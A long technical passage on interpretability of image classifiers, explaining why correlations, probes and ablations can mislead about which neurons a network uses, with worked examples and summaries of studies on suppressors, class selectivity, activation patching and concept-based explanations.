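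These cases break the rule that a signal independent of a response is not a cause of it. Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) draw that conclusion about brain signals in *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, where they also warn that a signal can correlate with a response without causing it, since both may depend on some other signal. The rule needs an assumption called faithfulness, which they make explicitly for their worked examples. Under faithfulness, if two quantities are causally connected, their effects don't happen to cancel out. An exact cancellation would usually be a coincidence in nature, but not in a trained network, because training rewards the network for cancelling whatever disturbs its answer.

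Weichwald and colleagues recommend supplementing the correlation by testing whether a signal still helps to predict the response once all the other signals are known. This test gives the right answer in both toy examples. An unused neuron adds nothing once we know the 100 that make up the score, and x₂ adds a great deal once we know x₁. But when two neurons carry nearly the same information, the test can miss both because neither adds much to the other. It can also miss indirect causes, because a neuron in an early layer adds nothing once we know the later neurons through which it acts.

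### Patterns and weights answer different questions

Haufe and colleagues draw a conclusion that seems to contradict the 512-neuron example. They argue that the covariances are *easier* to interpret than the weights, and that researchers should convert weights into covariances before interpreting them. For a single score, their conversion is

a = Σw / Var(f)

They call a the activation pattern and w the filter. Each entry of a is the average change in one channel when the score rises by one unit. The pattern is therefore the covariance derived above, divided by a constant. It is proportional to the weights if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in brain recordings.

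The argument comes from brain imaging. An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of many sources, and a classifier that predicts what someone is thinking of doing has to separate them. Some electrodes will get a large weight only because they help cancel a heartbeat or other disturbance. A surgeon who took large weights to mark the tissue responsible for a function might cut in the wrong place.

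Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 64-channel recordings in which a strong disturbance overlapped with a weak signal. They knew which channels contained the signal, so they could compare each method's result with the true pattern. The weights of three kinds of classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, and all three gave large weights to an area that contained no signal. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

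That is strong evidence about where a signal is, but it doesn't establish which neurons produce a network's score. The table compares the three kinds of neuron from the toy examples.

| Neuron | Change in the score if only this neuron rises by 1 | Covariance with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Used, one of 100 | 1 | 104 |
| Unused, one of 412 | 0 | 100 |
| Suppressor | −1 | 0 |

The middle column is the weight, which shows how the readout uses a neuron. The covariance shows where in the layer a change in the score tends to appear. Haufe and colleagues say that locating a signal and extracting it are complementary aims that need different analyses.

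The difference matters more for a network than for a brain. In a brain-imaging study, the classifier is the researcher's own tool, and nobody supposes that the brain uses its weights. ResNet-18's final weights, however, are part of what we are trying to explain. Preferring patterns therefore makes sense for probes, which researchers train separately, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the network's own readout.

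Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared two candidates for the direction in an image network that represents a concept, such as a timestamp printed over a medical photograph. One was the weight vector of a probe trained to detect the concept. The other was the pattern, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference between the average activations with and without it. They also made pairs of images that differed only in the concept and measured how the activations changed. The pattern was closer to the actual change in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, on all three datasets where they controlled the concept. The probe's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

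Much of the dispute over suppressors is about what "important" should mean. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the importance that a range of explanation methods assign to the suppressor in a two-channel example like the ones above. The covariance pattern gives it zero importance, while the gradient, removing the channel and shuffling its values all give it some. The paper counts this against those methods because it defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the correct answer. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know about the world, such as a doctor looking for signs of a disease, but the methods that flag the suppressor are right for someone who wants to know what the network depends on.

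*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppressors raise doubts about what it means for a model to use, or "depend on", a feature. The paper suggests lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. Suppose x₂ measures the light in a room. Brightening the room raises x₁ and x₂ equally, so the score stays the same. Changing x₂ inside the network while holding x₁ fixed does change the score. The network therefore uses the light neuron to keep its answer from depending on the light. It would be wrong to conclude from a large weight on that neuron that the classifier judges rooms by their lighting.

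### When the readout is not a weighted sum

All this assumes that we can read the weights from the network, as we can for the last layer of ResNet-18. We can't do that for an earlier layer, or for VGG-16, which has a deeper readout, and these are the cases where people are most likely to use correlations instead.

An unused neuron that varies with neurons affecting the score will generally correlate with the score, even if the readout is more complicated than a weighted sum. With such a readout, the closest thing to a weight is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when we nudge one neuron and hold the rest of the layer fixed. The gradient differs from image to image. If the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, the neurons' covariances with the score would equal Σ times the *average* gradient. Activations after ReLU don't follow one, so this is only a rough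 guide.

A non-linear readout also creates new ways for a neuron to matter without correlating. Say a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, equally often, and the next layers compute

f = ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(1 − h)

The score is 1 when the neuron is at 0 or 2, and 0 when the neuron is at 1. The score depends only on the neuron, but their correlation is zero because the score rises on both sides of the neuron's average.

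Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine this problem with a suppressor. Their example has two independent signals and one disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Across all the data, none of the three inputs correlates with this score, although the classifier needs all of them. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore approximate the classifier by a weighted sum near one example and calculate the covariance pattern there. This local pattern includes x₁ and x₂ but assigns zero to the suppressor x₃. The local gradient usually assigns x₃ a nonzero value, which correctly reflects the classifier's use of x₃.

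In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) tested whether cancelled disturbances are common in trained image networks or occur only in toy examples. They used the neurons of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they estimated which part of its input (the activations below it) carried its signal, removed that part, and checked how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly.

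A neuron's weight vector estimated its signal fairly well in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in the higher layers. Covariance patterns did much better throughout. For the fully connected layers, the best version used two patterns per neuron, one for inputs that make the neuron fire and another for inputs that don't. It separated them because ReLU discards the negative values and the weights need to cancel disturbances only when the neuron is active.

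The patterns' good scores are partly built in, because Kindermans and colleagues calculate the patterns by setting this leftover covariance to zero. The weights' poor scores are more informative, because they suggest that deep in the network, a neuron's weights depend at least as much on what it has to cancel as on what it detects. If so, many inputs can be important to a neuron's output but hardly correlate with it.

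### An embedding holds more than the readout relies on

Correlations can mislead only if the embedding contains information that has little effect on the decision. The clearest evidence of such information comes from experiments that replace only the readout.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by relying on the background. The network classified 98.1% of images correctly overall, but only 74.9% for the combination of bird and background where its accuracy was lowest. They then kept the embedding and replaced the final layer with one trained on a small set of images in which every combination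 was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, while overall accuracy fell to 94.2%.

The earlier layers were identical before and after, so information about the birds must already have been in the embedding. The old readout used this information, but the background could outweigh it. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a network trained on the same kind of images classified the birds correctly at least 93.7% of the time with its original final layer. The ResNet-50 may have learned about birds during its earlier training on ImageNet.

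Another of their experiments avoids both complications. They trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and, for example, a coat or a dress in the bottom half. In training, each digit always appeared with the same garment. When that pairing was broken in testing, the network relied on the digit and misclassified every image in the worst-performing group. Yet a new classifier trained on the same network's features identified the garment with high accuracy.

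The decision depended on the digit, but the garment always matched the digit in the training images. A direction that tracked the garment would therefore have correlated almost perfectly with the decision across those images.

However, when the bottom half was a car or a truck and the halves always matched, a new classifier could no longer tell well which of the two it was. Cars and trucks are much harder to recognise than digits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading correlations. So an embedding often contains more information than the readout relies on, but not all the information one might want.

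Some of this surplus information is present before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained probes on untrained networks with random weights. The probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet and from a ResNet-50. In images of large letters made up of small ones, probes on the AlexNet identified both the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Probes on the ResNet-50 did so about 25% of the time.

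An untrained network hasn't learned to decide anything, so these results can't reflect its reasoning. Random filters preserve much of the information in an image. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise one property, that property became easier to decode and the others became harder to decode, though accuracy on them stayed above chance. A neuron in a trained network may therefore carry information about texture only because training never removed it.

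Training can also remove useful information. When colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training.

The same control is useful for labels and dictionaries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Unlike the baselines described earlier, which randomized part of the dictionary, this one randomized the model. In the larger models, the scores for how well a written description identified the words that activate a feature were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers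 fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, which destroyed the structure of the text.

So a feature can be easy to describe because the input is orderly, even if the model has learned nothing. This experiment used text, where a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and random image networks might score worse. But in the trained language models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they became more abstract, while most features in the random models responded to only one word or a few, even in deep layers.

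## Carrying information about a class versus being used to recognise it

Correlation alone can't show whether a network uses a neuron, so researchers change the neuron and see what happens to the output. They have done this in several ways since 2018, and their results at first seemed contradictory.

### Selective, decodable and used

A neuron can respond selectively to a class even if we can't identify that class reliably from its activity. Even when a class can be decoded from a set of neurons, the network may not use those neurons to recognise it.

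The usual measure of selectivity is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the neuron is equally active for every class, and 1 means it is active for only one class.

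The index compares averages, so it can be high for a neuron that is almost useless for telling classes apart. Suppose a neuron fires for 2 out of every 100 bedrooms and for nothing else. Its index is 1, the maximum, but a probe that reads only this neuron misses 98% of the bedrooms and has a balanced accuracy of 51%. The index can also be low for a neuron that separates classes perfectly. If a neuron's activation is always 11 for a bedroom and 10 for anything else, its index is only 0.05, but a threshold of 10.5 separates bedrooms from everything else.

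Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, describe a set of neurons that carry decodable information the network doesn't use. They copy a network's last hidden layer and give every neuron in the copy an output weight of zero. A probe works equally well on either layer, but only the original affects the output.

### Selectivity and importance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a neuron's selectivity predicts its importance, as part of a study of why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

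Removing selective neurons did not consistently damage recognition more than removing unselective ones. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

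They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which is also high for neurons that carry information about several classes, and got similar results. They concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand a network. But they had only measured selectivity for classes, and acknowledged that neurons selective for features, such as snow or wheels, might behave differently.

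### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that a measure averaged over all classes can hide a large effect on a few of them. One unit in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet scene classifier responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

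Like the bed unit, more than half of the units in that layer were important to at least one class, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the unit was removed. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

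The worst result out of 365 classes will look fairly bad for any unit, partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's axes at random and removed one of the new directions at a time, again recording the worst-hit class. Removing a single unit damaged its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so chance doesn't explain the effect.

They also confirmed the earlier result. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but more damage to the class they affected most. This makes sense if an unselective unit helps a little with many classes and a selective one helps a lot with a few.

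Selectivity was still an imperfect guide to which class would suffer. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for every class. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. A classifier that used each unit's overlap with labelled concepts instead was right 39% of the time.

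The best-known example of this kind of damage comes from the ski-resort units in Bau and colleagues' VGG-16. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) reports that removing the "snow" unit alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. When Bau and colleagues kept only the 20 units most important for ski resorts and removed the other 492, the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, compared with 81.4% before, but its accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1%. For the average class, removing the 20 most important units left accuracy on that class at 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

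"Snow" is not a scene class, and a snow unit presumably responds to snowy places from several classes, so it may not be especially selective for any one class. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes tended to match concepts better than units important to one class or none. A search for class-selective units could therefore miss some of the most useful and understandable units.

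Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found similar damage in networks trained without class labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, they identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing these units caused separate recognition problems for the different categories.

### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the neuron in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective neuron at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimise:

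loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. This applies to every convolutional layer but not to the output layer, which has to be selective. The table shows the main results.

| Network and data | Change in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
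| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 20 | down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 10 | down about 1 point |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | strongly rewarded (α = 5) | down to about 25% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the weakest setting. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks penalised for selectivity had moved it from single neurons to combinations of neurons, where the index couldn't detect it. The highest selectivity they found in any combination had fallen too, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers.

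This is strong evidence that a network can recognise classes without very selective neurons in most of its layers. But an ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has. A network trained without a snow unit might learn to recognise ski resorts some other way, while the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied gets worse at recognising them when its snow unit is removed.

It is odd that networks develop selective neurons if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50s through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

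Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. When the penalty applied from the beginning, the network ended up clearly less accurate. When it began after one to five epochs, accuracy was almost the same as without a penalty. The selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from a stage when they were useful. The researchers suggest, as speculation, that the network is nearly linear at that stage, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones.

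Layer depth also helps explain the conflicting ablation results. In the early and middle layers of the trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons at random, but in the last group of layers it did more. General claims about "selective neurons" therefore group together neurons that behave quite differently.

### Probes and ablation on the same neurons

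In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared what probes can decode from groups of neurons with what happens when those neurons are removed. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, studying 50 classes in AlexNet and 8 each in VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101.

For each class, such as the junco (a small bird), they described every neuron in a layer by two numbers. Its selectivity was its average activation on juncos minus its average on other classes. Its magnitude was its average activation over all images. They divided the neurons into four equal strips by selectivity, then divided each strip into four by magnitude, which gave a 4 × 4 grid with the same number of neurons in every cell.

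They then ran two tests on each cell. In one, they trained a probe to identify the class using only that cell's neurons. In the other, they set all the cell's neurons to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. If "junco" fell from first place to fifth, the rank deficit was 4. They averaged the deficit over images of the class.

The probes did best on the neurons most selective for or against juncos, meaning those much more or much less active for juncos than for other classes. In all four networks, however, ablation caused the largest rank deficits when it removed the neurons that were both the most selective for the class and the most active. Removing the neurons selective against the class had no effect on recognising it, even though they were among the best for probes.

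The damage varied a lot. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing the most important cell for "bookcase" lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. For juncos, removing a cell never lowered it by more than 60 places, and the largest drop was in the penultimate layer. In AlexNet and VGG-16, few cells other than the most selective and active one mattered much. In ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, several others did, and in MobileNetV2 highly active cells were consistently important.

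These results suggest that the selectivity index predicts importance so poorly partly because it doesn't measure how active a neuron is. A neuron that averages 0.3 on bedrooms and 0.1 elsewhere has an index of 0.5, and so does one that averages 30 and 10. If their weights are similar, the second neuron can have a much larger effect on later layers.

But some of the pattern may come from the method. Zeroing an active neuron is a bigger change than zeroing a nearly silent one. This is a particular problem for neurons that are selective against a class. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on bedrooms and 4 on kitchens, with a weight of −0.3 for "bedroom". Setting it to zero has no effect on photographs of bedrooms, but raises the bedroom score by 1.2 on photographs of kitchens. The neuron helps stop the network from calling kitchens bedrooms, but a test that uses only photographs of bedrooms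 can't detect this. The results of Hayne and colleagues are good evidence that many decodable groups aren't needed to recognise a class when it is present, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use them at all.

Hayne and colleagues mention other limitations. They chose the grid size by hand, looked only at selectivity for classes, and measured only the final output. A cell also contains different numbers of neurons in different layers, which makes layers hard to compare.

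Another approach is to measure a neuron's effect along with its activation. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) did this for the channels of a ResNet-50 in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. The simplest version of their measure, which Colin's group also used, multiplies a neuron's activation by the score's sensitivity to it. Melander and colleagues mostly used a more elaborate version, in which the contributions add up to the score. Activation alone doesn't show whether a channel's contribution is negative, and even a very active channel's can be. They trained autoencoders to find groups of channels that contribute together and groups that are active together. It took fewer removals to stop the network recognising a class when they chose channels by contribution than by activation. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy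 on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected.

### A network that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions within one vision transformer. They trained it to count one to ten black shapes on a plain background, which it learned to do perfectly. A vision transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image. It also has a CLS token, which collects information from the patches and produces the answer.

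They tested the tokens with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the network into another. One image contained two objects, A and B, and the other was identical but without B. A is in both images, so copying its token from one run to the other should make no difference if the token represents only A. But in the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1.

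Copying an object token in these layers could change the answer, even though probes could recover the count only weakly from the object tokens. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying the tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token were also accurate from the middle layers onwards, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers.

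The object tokens in the final layers are a convincing case of information that is present but unused. The CLS token is a less clear case because Huang and Chang suggest that the network is still adding information to it from the patches in the middle layers, which could overwrite whatever the researchers copied in. The weak probe results also need care, since the probes were linear and the count could be there in a form they can't read.

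Copying a token also didn't transfer an exact count. In one test with three objects, copying the rectangle's token into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The experiments used a single network and 20 pairs of simple artificial images. They show that information can be decodable without affecting the output, or affect the output without being decodable, but not how often this happens in ordinary classifiers.

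### When ablation is misleading

Ablation is better evidence of use than a probe, but it can both hide a neuron's importance and exaggerate it.

Redundancy is the most common reason a neuron's role in recognising a class is hidden. Suppose two neurons respond to beds, and the next layer responds if at least one of them is active. The bed signal disappears only when both neurons are removed, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Large networks probably have a lot of redundancy. When Casper and colleagues made ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 networks wider, the networks' ability to lose units without changing their answers grew faster than the networks themselves.

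Redundancy can also make a neuron look much more important than it is. Casper and colleagues describe a layer with two identical copies of every neuron, where the output weights of each pair nearly cancel. Say both copies have an activation of 2, with weights of 5.5 and −4.5. Together they add 2 to the score. Removing the first copy changes the pair's contribution to −9, and removing the second changes it to 11. Both copies look crucial, although either one alone, with its weight changed to 1, would also add 2.

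*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that ablation and patching measure different things and can disagree when information is redundant. An ablation with no effect doesn't by itself show that a component is unimportant, and a successful patching experiment doesn't by itself show that the component is necessary.

The effect of one neuron may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports on a language model with about 250,000 neurons of the type tested. The median effect of removing one was 0.000024, while the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect was about 0.0001. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of about 100 neurons. Image classifiers have far fewer neurons, and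 the bed unit shows that single ones can have measurable effects. But a ranking of hundreds of neurons by tiny drops in overall accuracy may still be mostly noise.

Testing groups of neurons helps with both problems. In a ten-class image network, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that removing filters chosen using a record of their class selectivity lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while removing random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. Selectivity may therefore be a better guide to a group's importance than to a single neuron's.

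Damaging part of a network can also change how the rest of it behaves. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers remove parts of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, which makes the removed parts look less important. They also describe the opposite problem in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to disrupt other regions that could have supported singing without it.

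Finally, ablation can put a layer into a state that no image would produce. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their average activation did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many neurons are at zero most of the time. If a neuron has an activation of 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

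Values that are each normal for their own neuron can form a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and all its activations for one class lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Taking the first neuron's value from the first point and the second neuron's value from the second point gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

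Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a part of the network that normally does nothing. For example, suppose a bed neuron h₁ and a pillow neuron h₂ have equal activations in every real photograph, and the score is

f = h₂ − 5 × ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

The second term is always zero on real photographs, so the score is just h₂. If both activations are 2, the score is 2. Setting h₁ to zero makes the second term nonzero and lowers the score to 2 − 10 = −8. Deleting the whole term that contains the bed neuron would not change the score of any real photograph, even though setting h₁ to zero makes the neuron look essential.

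*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions methods that reduce this problem by replacing an activation with its value from another input, or by choosing the replacement value to distort the network as little as possible. Replacing one value at a time can still create unnatural combinations, as the circle shows. Researchers disagree about how often normally inactive pathways cause misleading results in practice.

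### What a claim of use requires

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should decide exactly what they are claiming and then match the evidence to it. A successful probe supports the claim that a class can be decoded from a layer. An intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes the output, for the kinds of change and images tested. It doesn't show that the network recognises the class only in that layer, or that the effect will be the same on very different images.

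Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If removing a neuron lowers the bedroom score, the neuron is relevant to the score. Its role is what it does, and several roles could produce the same drop. The neuron might detect beds, respond to soft fabrics, or cancel the effect of warm light on other neurons. To identify the role, researchers need to predict what should change and what should stay the same under each explanation.

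Suppose someone claims that a network uses neuron 41 to recognise bedrooms by their beds. To show that the neuron is relevant, researchers should change its activation and measure the effect on each class separately, including on photographs that don't show bedrooms. They should compare this with the effect of changing random neurons or directions, and check that the result holds for more than one replacement value. If changing the neuron has no effect, they should test it together with others that respond to beds before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

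To show that the neuron's role is to detect beds, researchers also need to edit the photographs. Removing the bed should lower both the neuron's activation and the bedroom score, while removing a lamp should leave the neuron's activation unchanged. If the bed affects the score mainly through this neuron, then holding the neuron at its original value should prevent most of the drop caused by removing the bed. If the score falls just as far anyway, the network mostly gets its information about the bed from elsewhere.

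Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold when conditions change, such as after retraining the network from a different random start. The new network may have no neuron that matches neuron 41, but may still recognise bedrooms by their beds using several neurons together. The claim about beds would then hold for both networks, but the claim about a single neuron only for the first. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice to explain a network through its neurons, rather than through directions or larger groups, as a hypothesis to test.

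## How well understandable features predict what a model does

If a scene classifier responds to beds, pillows and windows, researchers can test how much of its behaviour these concepts account for by trying to predict its answers from the concepts alone. The results depend heavily on how they encode the concepts and which of the network's outputs they try to match.

### What fidelity measures

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define fidelity using an explanation E(x) of an image x, a rule s that turns the explanation into a predicted output, and a distance d between that prediction and the network's real output f(x):

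error = average over images of d( f(x), s(E(x)) )

For example, a photograph's explanation might be "bed and pillow", and the rule might add 3 points to the bedroom score for a bed and 1 for a pillow. If the network's real score is 4.6, the rule's prediction of 4 is off by 0.6. An explanation with perfect fidelity has an error of zero on every image.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that the rule connecting the concepts to the output should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the answer. If the rule is a second neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the output.

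High fidelity doesn't show that the network uses the concepts in the explanation. Suppose a network recognises bedrooms only by their beds. We test it on 1,000 photographs, 400 of which contain a lamp, and it labels 360 of those 400 and 30 of the other 600 as bedrooms. The explanation "it's a bedroom if there's a lamp" correctly predicts the network's label for 360 + 570 = 930 photographs, or 93%, even though removing the lamps wouldn't change any of the labels.

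Conversely, a feature that decides the answer for only one photograph in a thousand has a causal effect, but leaving it out of an explanation barely changes the average error.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an explanation can depend on the photographs used to produce it. It explains the same ResNet-18 scene classifier using two collections of photographs with hand-labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Since the network was the same, the difference must come from the photographs and their labels.

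They also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the five main concepts in its explanation scored 39.9 (toilet), 18.8 (shower), 12.6 (countertop), 11.1 (bathtub) and 9.6 (screen door). A network that can hardly detect screen doors seems unlikely to use them to recognise bathrooms. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because researchers had trained a whole network to recognise the classes, but only a linear probe on fixed features to recognise the concepts.

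### Four ways to connect concepts to outputs

In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), researchers train a linear probe for a concept such as "bed" and use its weights as the direction v. They then calculate how fast the "bedroom" score changes along v, which is called the sensitivity. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the sensitivity is w · v, where w is the vector of weights for "bedroom". If v is 0.8 times neuron 41 plus 0.6 times neuron 200, and those neurons' weights for "bedroom" are 0.3 and −0.1, the sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18.

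TCAV therefore measures the effect of a direction, but it doesn't predict the network's output. The direction may also represent the concept poorly. For each of 32 concepts, *Overlooked Factors* compared the direction TCAV found using the ADE20k dataset with the one it found using Pascal. The probes detected the concepts fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Whether moving along the "bed" direction raises or lowers the bedroom score could therefore depend on which dataset was used.

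Interpretable basis decomposition (IBD) also learns directions for concepts, but then splits the class score into parts:

bedroom score = a₁ × (amount of bed) + a₂ × (amount of pillow) + … + residual

The weights a cannot be negative. If a score of 10 consists of 4 points from "bed", 2 from "pillow" and 4 from the residual, the parts add up exactly, but the named concepts account for only 6 points.

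ELUDE takes its concepts from people's labels instead of from the network's activations. It finds a weighted sum of these labels that predicts the network's chosen class, and measures how much of the network's behaviour the labels can't explain. Since the labels never pass through the network, a good prediction shows only that the labels correlate with the network's answers.

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network computes a score for each concept, and another computes the answer from those scores. A person can correct a concept score and see how the answer changes. Although the answer depends on the scores, the concept labels may not explain it faithfully, because a score labelled "bed" can contain information beyond whether there is a bed.

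### Completeness, and a test with random concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still be far from enough to explain a network's predictions. They proposed a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. They reduce each image to its amounts of those concepts, train a small network to rebuild the embedding from these amounts, and pass the result through the original readout. The score compares the resulting accuracy with the original network's:

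completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

If the network is right 80% of the time, the concepts give 74% and guessing gives 50%, completeness is 24 / 30 = 0.8.

Scoring the set as a whole matters when the output depends on a combination of concepts. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if a photograph contains either a bed or a sofa but not both, and each appears independently in half of all photographs. Knowing only whether there is a bed predicts the output with 50% accuracy, so the bed concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two concepts together have a completeness of 1. TCAV can miss such concepts because it measures only the effect of small steps along one direction.

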